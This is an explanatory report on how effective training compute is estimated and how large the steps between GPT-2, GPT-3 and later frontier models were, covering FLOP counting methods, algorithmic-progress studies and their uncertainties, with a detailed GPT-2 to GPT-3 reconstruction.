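# Estimated effective-compute steps between GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and later frontier AI models

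## What effective compute is and how a step between models is calculated

Effective compute measures how much computation went into training an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more computation, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. Effective compute combines both in one number. Researchers use it to compare successive models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and to forecast how capable later ones will be.

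These numbers also matter for regulation. Some proposals would limit each new AI model to a fixed multiple of the previous model's effective compute. To tell whether a limit of, say, 10× is strict or generous, we need to know how large past multiples were. Developers rarely publish them, so outsiders have to estimate them, and the estimates depend a good deal on definitions.

### The units and the formula

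The basic unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest training runs passed 10^25 FLOP some years ago, so people usually compare runs in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 is 2 OOMs and a factor of 3 is about half an OOM.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model's raw compute is the number of FLOP in its final training run, which produced the released version, with no adjustment for better methods.

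Effective compute is raw compute times an algorithmic multiplier, relative to a stated reference method. The multiplier is the factor by which a newer method reduces the compute needed to match an older method's performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls it the compute-equivalent gain and gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which has a gain of 2.

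A step is the ratio of a later model's compute to an earlier model's. Write C for raw compute and m for the multiplier relative to the reference. The effective step is then

(C_new × m_new) / (C_old × m_old) = (C_new / C_old) × (m_new / m_old)

or, in words, the raw step times the algorithmic multiplier gained between the two models. The reference method drops out. Two analysts who pick different reference methods will disagree about a model's effective compute and can still agree about the step.

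In a hypothetical case, an older model used 10^24 FLOP and a newer one used 3 × 10^25, a raw step of 30×. Between the two models, the developer found methods that need 4 times less compute for the same result, so the effective step is 30 × 4 = 120×. In logarithms the factors add, with log10(30) ≈ 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from raw compute and log10(4) ≈ 0.6 OOMs from algorithms, for a total of about 2.1 OOMs. The sum shows how much each source contributed, here roughly 70% from raw compute and 30% from algorithms. If the developer had kept raw compute at 10^24 FLOP, the better methods would still have produced an effective step of 4×, so a limit on raw compute alone would miss part of the growth.

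Ho and colleagues made this calculation for the whole field. They estimated that better pre-training methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000× more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Together these give a 22-billion-fold increase, or 4.3 plus 6.0 OOMs, so physical compute supplied a little under 60% of the total in logarithmic terms. However, they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data, and they warn that some innovations stop helping as models get larger while others only help large models. An algorithmic multiplier is therefore specific to a particular scale and measure of performance.

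A generation is a developer's whole-number release, such as GPT-3 or GPT-4. A company can give the next number to a model of any size, so "one generation" is not a unit of compute, though people often use it as one.

### Two ways to count raw compute

When a developer doesn't publish a model's raw compute, there are two main ways to work it out. One counts operations:

raw compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

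Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it processes. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Training then sends the error back through the network (the backward pass) to work out how to change each parameter. This takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP, because each layer computes two sets of corrections, one for its own parameters and one to pass back to the previous layer. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens count each time.

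The calculation counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses an eighth of them at a time, counting all of them overstates its compute eightfold.

The other way starts from the hardware:

raw compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation, the weak point of the method, is the share of that peak the chips achieve. It is always well under 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, but the older guide lists reported figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run generating answers,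 which keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pre-training at two Chinese companies and a lower range for reinforcement learning. Peak speed can also mislead, because it depends on the numerical precision of the calculation. The developers of one medical language model did not report the precision, and Epoch AI estimates that this could change the result by a factor of 4.

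The two methods agree closely when good information is available. Epoch AI applies both to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours, which at 312 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The first estimate is 9% higher. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because this doesn't require guessing utilisation.

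Llama 2 is unusually well documented. Meta let people download the model and published its size, the number of tokens it was trained on and the chip-hours used. Companies that keep their models closed mostly publish none of these. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but lacked confirmed training details, including Anthropic's Claude 3. In Epoch AI's current database, 1,429 of 3,731 models have a figure for training compute. Only 860 list the number of chips, 558 the training time, and 63 a measured utilisation of the preferred kind. Developers that do disclose details can be vague. Epoch AI mentions "months" of training time and "trillions" of data points.

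Analysts fill the gaps with leaks, podcast remarks by engineers, satellite images of data centres, and comparisons with similar models. As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve of benchmark performance against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain an undisclosed model's scores. This can distort effective-compute steps because it assumes the undisclosed model's methods are about as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. If the developer has found much better methods, the estimate of raw compute will include that gain, and applying an algorithmic multiplier afterwards will count it twice.

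### How far off the estimates can be

Most published figures for training compute trace back to Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps the most comprehensive public database of the computation behind AI models. Sources that make no estimates of their own also use its figures, including the widely used chart in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

Epoch AI gives most of its entries a confidence label. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges have been 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. Epoch AI uses "Confident" when a company reports its chips and training time in a technical paper, and "Likely" when the estimate comes from a detailed leak. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative"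 entry, because that estimate relies on secondhand reports of the model's training time and hardware.

A step divides one estimate by another, so it inherits both errors. If the errors are independent, they combine in logarithms as the square root of the sum of squares. Two "Confident" estimates, each good to about half an OOM, give a ratio good to about 0.7 OOMs, or a factor of nearly 5. Here is what that does to the 30× raw step of the invented example:

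| Labels of the two estimates | 90% band on their ratio | An estimated 30× step could be |
|---|---|---|
| Both Confident | 4.7× either way | 6× to 140× |
| Confident and Likely | 13× either way | 2.3× to 385× |
| Confident and Speculative | 37× either way | 0.8× to 1,100× |
| Both Speculative | 130× either way | 0.2× to 3,900× |

Taken literally, the bottom two rows allow for the newer model having used less compute than the older one, but in practice the uncertainty is usually smaller. The label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and size of training data), so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests. Analysts who study a particular model can often narrow the range as well. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it put GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the 10th and 90th percentiles, a factor of 2.2 either side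 of the middle. Errors shared by both estimates also cancel in the ratio. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for two models that both achieved 30%, both estimates are a third too high but the ratio is unaffected.

The algorithmic multiplier is also uncertain, because researchers infer it from performance data rather than observe it directly. If it too is accurate to within a factor of 3, the uncertainty in the top row grows from 4.7× to 6.7×. The same error adds little to the uncertainty when the compute figure is labelled "Speculative".

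Developers can estimate training compute far more accurately than outsiders can. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must estimate the training compute of their general-purpose models to see whether they cross certain legal thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) allow either counting method, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. The ratio of two such estimates is off by a factor of 1.9 at most. Much of the uncertainty about past steps therefore comes from secrecy, and requiring developers to report their compute would remove most of the uncertainty about raw compute.

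### What to count, and from when

Better data would still leave three choices open, and each of them can change a step with no new fact about the models.

Before a final training run, developers run smaller-scale experiments, test ideas that fail, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If the share changes between models, the step in total development compute differs from the step in final runs. For example, if the final run was 20% of all the compute behind the older model and 10% of the compute behind the newer one, a 30× step in final runs is a 60× step in total development compute.

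Sources also differ on what counts as part of the final run. The European Commission excludes exploratory research but includes the compute used to generate synthetic (machine-written) training data that isn't publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Denain and Wu instead group synthetic data with experiments, outside the final run. Neither approach is wrong, but a ratio between two models is inconsistent if each model's compute was counted differently.

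Analysts often get the algorithmic multiplier by compounding a yearly rate of improvement over the time between two models, so it depends on which dates they use. Epoch AI's database records the date of publication, announcement or release, which comes after training ends. In its spending estimates, Epoch AI allows about three months for this delay, but companies can hold a finished model for much longer. Suppose two models came out 30 months apart, the older one eight months after its training ended and the newer one two months after. Their training runs then ended 36 months apart. If methods improve 3× a year, the multiplier is 16× by release dates and 27× by the end of training. The choice of dates doesn't change the raw step, but it does change any yearly growth rate calculated from it.

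Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out in late 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that it added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model, or at most about 0.1 OOMs. It matters more now because developers have scaled it up. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built GPT-5 by doing as much post-training as it could on a relatively small model. If two models each use 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, but post-training rises from 10^24 FLOP in the first to 10^25 FLOP in the second, the raw step between them is 1.8× when both stages are counted, and there is no step when only pre-training is counted.

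Epoch AI's definition of training compute includes both pre-training and post-training. The multiplier Ho and colleagues estimated covers only pre-training and deliberately excludes better fine-tuning and prompting techniques. Multiplying the two therefore treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pre-training and omits improvements in post-training methods.

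## How gains from better algorithms are estimated

A developer can count the raw compute used in its own training run. The algorithmic multiplier is harder to measure because it compares that run with a hypothetical larger one that would have reached the same performance with older methods. Researchers estimate the multiplier by fitting a trend to many published models, by multiplying together the gains from separate innovations, or by training small models with and without a given innovation and comparing the results.

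### Fitting a trend to hundreds of models

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered test results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. They had all the details they needed for 231 of the models. Every test measured how well a model predicts the next token of a fixed text, either Wikipedia articles or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The score is the model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better.

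They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants to estimate. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. Ho and colleagues modeled algorithmic progress by assuming that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this effect grows exponentially with time. A model trained t years after a reference date then performs as if it had N × e^(g_N × t) parameters and D × e^(g_D × t) tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the algorithmic multiplier on compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D.

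Each of the two rates is a ratio of fitted values. For data, the rate g_D is how fast loss falls from year to year at a fixed dataset size (0.036) divided by β, which describes how fast loss falls as datasets grow (0.040). That gives 0.9 a year. The same calculation for parameters gives 0.004 / 0.068, or about 0.06. The two rates sum to 0.96 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues' headline figure, a median over many resamplings of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

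Halving every 8.4 months equals an improvement of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, roughly 2–6× a year, and cites a single 2024 study for it. Compounding widens the interval quickly. Over 30 months, the central estimate is 12× and the interval is 4× to 100×.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted held-out models gave a combined halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a cruder check, they picked an older model and tracked how little compute later models needed to match it. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, so the choice of target alone changed the halving time by a factor of 2.5.

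The fit also estimates the total much more reliably than its parts. Neither 0.036 nor 0.004 is statistically distinguishable from zero individually. When one goes up in the resamplings, the other tends to go down, and their sum stays positive about 95% of the time. The 8.4-month figure is therefore little help in determining whether progress came from better use of parameters or better use of data. It also includes improvements in data quality, which many people wouldn't call algorithmic.

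### Whether the fit separates algorithms from scale

The newer models in the sample are mostly larger as well, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether better algorithms or greater size improved the scores. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that the formula treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods. In reality, some have better methods than others, and developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

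This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes those models' whole advantage to size, although part of it comes from better methods, and estimated progress comes out too low. If developers with better methods instead match their rivals with smaller runs, size looks less useful than it is, and estimated progress comes out too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when good methods went with large datasets and 93% when they went with small ones, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of the bias depends on assumptions about how much developers differ.

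Some evidence suggests that the real bias is upward. Experiments that keep the training methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at 0.04. Since β is the denominator of the ratio, using the experimental value would divide the exponential growth rate by about nine. Progress of 2.7× a year would become about 1.1×, and the 30-month multiplier would drop from 12× to 1.3×.

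Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and attributed it to scale. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and competing scaling laws have similar slopes across much of that range. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure and grants that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is also hard to reconcile with direct experiments, which find gains of around 1.5× a year even from public methods at small scale. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a member of Ho's team, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the review gives the interval as 1.5× to 64× a year. Over 30 months, that compounds to between 3× and more than 30,000×, so the upper end is no longer a useful limit.

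*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools Ho and colleagues' rate with an estimate from computer vision, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 9 months (interval 4 to 25). Ho and colleagues borrowed their statistical approach from the vision study, so the same bias could affect both estimates, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

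### Newer trend fits

Later studies use capability tests instead of next-token loss, and most of them find faster progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depends on its training compute, release period and developer. Reaching a given score took 7.5× less compute in the last release period than in the first. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year. On a test of difficult mathematics, the same method gave 11× instead of 7.5×.

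The estimates for individual models matter more to anyone reconstructing a particular step. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41× more efficiently than models at the 10th. Developers also differed widely on average, with DeepSeek 2.3× more efficient than small developers and Microsoft 60.5×. The gap between the two is more likely to come from Microsoft's use of synthetic data to train its small Phi models than from training methods that were 26 times better. That data suited this sort of test, and the compute estimate (6 × parameters × tokens) leaves out any compute used to produce it. Either way, the efficiency gain between two models from one company can differ greatly from the field's average.

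*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median line implies that compute requirements fell 16× a year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average implies about 60×. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and several rest on only two or three models. One critic suspected that inefficient starting points such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. Other objections are harder to test, including that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and that reasoning models move some compute from training to use.

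Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly someone can reproduce a capability that already exists. A follower can skip much of the work by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, but the first developer to reach a capability has no such model to copy. An effective-compute step between two frontier models should count only gains that help the leading developer, so Scher's rate is probably too high for that purpose.

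The Epoch AI review's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, including gains from post-training. Its author is uneasy about this figure because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. The review attributes much of the gain to better data, and much of the rest to a few innovations that help more at larger scale.

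### Multiplying the gains from separate innovations

One can also list the known innovations, estimate how much compute each one saves, and multiply the savings, rather than fitting a trend. In early 2024 one analyst did this informally for GPT-3 and estimated that OpenAI would need about 170× less compute to train an equally capable model four years later.

Most of the factors are changes to the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that every GPT model uses. The analyst gave each factor a range and sampled from all of them:

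| Factor | Saving in FLOP (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better Transformer design and training recipe | 1.25–6× | A 6× saving in small experiments, reduced for larger models |
| Mixture of experts | 1.25–5× (90% range) | Published savings of 4–7×, reduced because some shrink with scale |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 1.5–4.5× | Calculation from scaling laws |
| Better data | 1–6× | Small models trained on carefully filtered web text |
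| Unpublished methods | 1.5–13× | A guess from OpenAI's apparent lead over rivals |

A saving of 170× in four years is 3.6× a year. Ho and colleagues' rate would give 52× over the same four years. Most of the difference comes from the last row, which covers methods that nobody outside OpenAI can check. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the first four factors multiply to about 44×, which roughly agrees with Ho and colleagues' rate. The 170× estimate describes what was possible in early 2024, so to apply it to an earlier model, we would have to remove the gains that came after that model.

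The analyst estimated separately that OpenAI could keep its chips busier and use lower-precision arithmetic, which raised the total saving in hardware to about 413×. These gains belong with raw compute, since a count of FLOP already reflects how busy the chips were. Developers' statements may mix them with gains from better algorithms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods gave about 4× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that such figures probably include better use of hardware. Multiplying them by growth in compute would then count the same gain twice.

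Chinchilla rebalancing has the firmest basis of the five. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that implied most extra compute should go into parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and the new balance is named after their model, Chinchilla. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Under the newer rule, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens should do slightly better. Training it would take 6 × 30 billion × 610 billion = 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 3× less than the 3.1 × 10^23 used for GPT-3.

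Ho and colleagues calculated that the saving would be 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4× for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The saving grows with scale because the older rule becomes less accurate for larger runs. It's a one-time gain, since a developer that already balances parameters and data correctly can't get it again.

### Testing innovations by removing them

Multiplying assumes that a 2× saving and a 3× saving combine to make 6×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using ablations, in which they put the older version of one component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They did this in a small Transformer for five kinds of component, including the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and the way the model represents word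 order. Most of the changes reduced compute by less than 2× each.

Then they compared a model with all the changes to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of language model common before the Transformer. The modern model needed 7.9× less compute, whereas multiplying the individual gains had given an estimate of 21.7×. Presumably some of the innovations fix the same weakness, so their gains overlap. The analyst behind the 170× figure tried to allow for overlap by estimating each factor as if the earlier ones were already in place, but had no measurements to base the adjustment on.

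Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of only about 76×, even with generous figures from other studies for mixture of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of 22,000×.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12.0×, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7×. These multiply to 44×, but the measured gain from combining the newest recipe and newest data was only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, so here too the product is about three times the measured gain.

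Patel and Han list reasons why 1.57× is probably low for a frontier developer. Some innovations mainly keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear as a compute saving in a small run. They tested only public recipes, and most of their datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, so the estimate leaves out text that companies buy or generate. The estimated gains from data could instead be too high for large models, since careful filtering may matter less when a model has room to learn from lower-quality text too.

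### Why the multiplier depends on scale and on the reference model

Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap between 76× and 22,000×. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that loss falls faster with compute for Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the Transformer to reach the loss target of their combined test, and 29× as much to reach a stricter target.

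The gap keeps growing because the two architectures' losses fall at different rates as compute increases. Suppose a Transformer's loss, above the minimum that no amount of training can remove, falls as C^(−b), where C is training compute, and an LSTM's falls as C^(−a), with b larger than a. If an LSTM needs m times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with C, then (m × C)^(−a) must be proportional to C^(−b). The multiplier m is therefore proportional to C^(b/a − 1), which rises without limit as C grows. If the two slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and m would be the same at every scale.

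Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their slopes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and get a 352× gain from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Chinchilla rebalancing contributes another 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times larger. The switch to Transformers and Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88% of Gundlach and colleagues' total in logarithmic terms.

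The Epoch AI review points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale, since few people have tried. When they changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two innovations still supplied most of the gain.

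If they are right, the step formula needs a qualification, because the reference method cancels out of an effective step only if the multiplier is the same at every scale. If two Transformers have identical recipes but the newer one is trained with 100 times more compute, the multiplier measured against a Transformer doesn't change and the effective step is 100×. Measured against an LSTM, the step is larger. In Gundlach and colleagues' projection, the advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1× a year, so the advantage grows about 2.2× for each tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier is then 5× larger for the newer model and the effective step is 500×, although the recipe hasn't changed.

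*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the one-time switch to Transformers kept showing up as new progress in Ho and colleagues' fitted trend for as long as models grew. The post's guess is that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, core training methods improved by less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

All the GPT models are Transformers, so it makes sense to measure a step between two of them against the older model's recipe. Measured this way, the gain from better algorithms depends little on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that had four components reverted to their 2017 versions, and found almost identical scaling slopes. Chinchilla rebalancing is the exception, because the gain from it depends on how large the older model was.

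### Applying a long-run rate to one interval

Compounding a yearly rate over the months between two models assumes steady progress, and Ho and colleagues say their method can't give reliable figures for short periods. Their average covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the move to Transformers. They estimate the gain from that move at 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or nearly two years' worth of progress. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so compounding the average from 2019 onward counts part of that gain as progress made after GPT-2.

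Progress within the Transformer era was also uneven. Epoch AI's summary of the paper equates Chinchilla rebalancing with 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress. The rebalancing arrived in 2022, too late for GPT-3 but in time for GPT-4. Considering this gain alone, a smooth trend will therefore tend to overstate the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and understate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed by splitting their data at different years. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before, and the other splits made little difference, but they say the data are too sparse to detect a moderate change. Most of their models are also much smaller than the ones compared in this report, and were trained with less than 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 30 times that much compute, and GPT-4 used far more than GPT-3.

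Applying each yearly rate to two models 30 months apart allows a direct comparison of the methods. The second rate for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the gains after the first Transformers (3.7 × 2.6 = 9.6×), spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | Per year | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, against early Transformers | Published methods, mostly without data | 1.46× | 2.6× |
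| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at small scale | 1.57× | 3.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against LSTMs | The same methods plus the switch to Transformers | 2.1× | 6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | Trend in next-token loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 12× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Trend in MMLU-Pro scores, 2023–2025 | 3.5× | 22× |
| Component estimate of early 2024 | Published and secret methods since GPT-3 | 3.6× | 25× |
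| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 320× |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1,000× |

The last two rows describe recent models and include gains from post-training, so they are a poor guide to the steps before GPT-4. The first two are probably too low for a company like OpenAI, which had unpublished data and methods of its own. For an early step of this length, a multiplier between about 3× and 25× (0.5 to 1.4 OOMs) is defensible. The range narrows in proportion for a shorter interval, provided no single large innovation falls inside it.

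## From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in the post *Better Language Models*, and released GPT-3 16 months later, in June 2020. This is the best-documented step in the series because OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the number of tokens it trained on. Most analysts put the increase in raw compute at about 75×. Their estimates of the increase in effective compute range from 75× to 325×, depending on whether they think GPT-3 also had better algorithms.

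### GPT-3's compute

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the published figure. Using the rounded 175 billion parameters gives 3.15 × 10^23.

This leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its window. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the omitted part, as a share of the rest, as the window length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For GPT-3 that is 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or 1.4%, and for GPT-2 it is 1,024 / (12 × 1,600), or 5.3%. Including attention would lower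 the ratio between the two models by about 4%, much less than the uncertainty about GPT-2.

### GPT-2's compute

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-2 had 1.542 billion parameters and trained on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It doesn't give the total number of tokens processed in training. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), which follows GPT-2's setup for some of its experiments, therefore uses a chosen figure of 80 billion tokens.

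The total is the number of tokens in WebText times the number of epochs OpenAI trained for. Outside estimates of WebText's size roughly agree. Kaplan and colleagues got 22.9 billion tokens from 96 gigabytes of an extended version using GPT-2's tokenizer, so WebText's 40 gigabytes should hold about 9.5 billion. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) gets 10 billion from a rule of thumb of 4 bytes per token. The 2019 paper on *BLiMP*, a grammar test for language models, estimates 8 billion, but it divides by average word length, and many words take more than one token.

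The number of passes is much less certain. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, lists it as "Not reported (20 or 100)". Thomas worked out about 42 from a report by someone who had tried to replicate the model, and calls the numbers shaky. GPT-2 needed 6 × 1.542 billion ≈ 9.25 billion FLOP per token, so each guess implies a figure for its compute:

| Assumption about GPT-2's training | Tokens processed | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | Raw step to GPT-3 |
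|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over WebText | 9.5 billion | 0.09 × 10^21 | 3,600× |
| Same length as Kaplan and colleagues' default run | 131 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 260× |
| 20 passes (Komatsuzaki's lower figure) | 160 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 | 210× |
| 100 passes over 3 billion tokens (an old entry in Epoch AI's database) | 300 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 | 110× |
| 42 passes (Thomas) | 420 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 | 80× |
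| 100 passes (Komatsuzaki's higher figure) | 800 billion | 7.4 × 10^21 | 42× |

The usual estimate of GPT-2's training compute, 4 × 10^21 FLOP, corresponds to about 45 passes over the training data. Dividing GPT-3's training compute, rounded to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by that estimate gives the 75× that most people quote. The unrounded GPT-3 figure gives 79×.

We can rule out a single pass over the training data. Brown and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on GPT-2, write that a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model took tens of petaflop/s-days, against several thousand for GPT-3. A single pass would have used about one petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. If "tens" means 10 to 100, the raw step is between 36× and 364×. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their detailed calculations have no entry for GPT-2, and the figure may describe their own 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3,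 which took 27.5 petaflop/s-days.

A separate estimate comes from the hardware used to train GPT-2. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) lists this as 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours. Google rated a board of four of these chips at 420 trillion FLOP per second. If the 32 were boards, their peak total was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At a typical utilisation of 30–50%, that is 2.4 to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, for a raw step of roughly 75× to 130×. The paper's upper cost estimate of $43,008 fits this reading, since it works out at $8 an hour for each of the 32, which was Google's price for a whole board. If they were single chips, GPT-2 used a quarter as much compute and the step was between 310× and 510×.

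So 75× is a reasonable central figure, but most of the alternatives give a larger step. A range of 40× to 300× covers nearly all of them.

### Whether GPT-3 had better algorithms

In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reads the GPT-3 paper as describing "basically a simple scaleup". On this reading, the algorithmic multiplier is close to 1, so the effective step is about the same as the raw one. In a spreadsheet, another analyst instead assumes that methods improved 3× a year, which compounds to 4.3× over 16 months and gives an effective step of 325×.

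Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months gives a similar answer, since it allows 1.9 halvings in 16 months, for a multiplier of 3.7×. The two ends of their interval are far apart even over this short a period:

| Assumed algorithmic progress | Multiplier over 16 months | Effective step, from a 75× raw step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 75× |
| Halving every 14.3 months | 2.2× | 160× |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 3.7× | 280× |
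| 3× a year | 4.3× | 325× |
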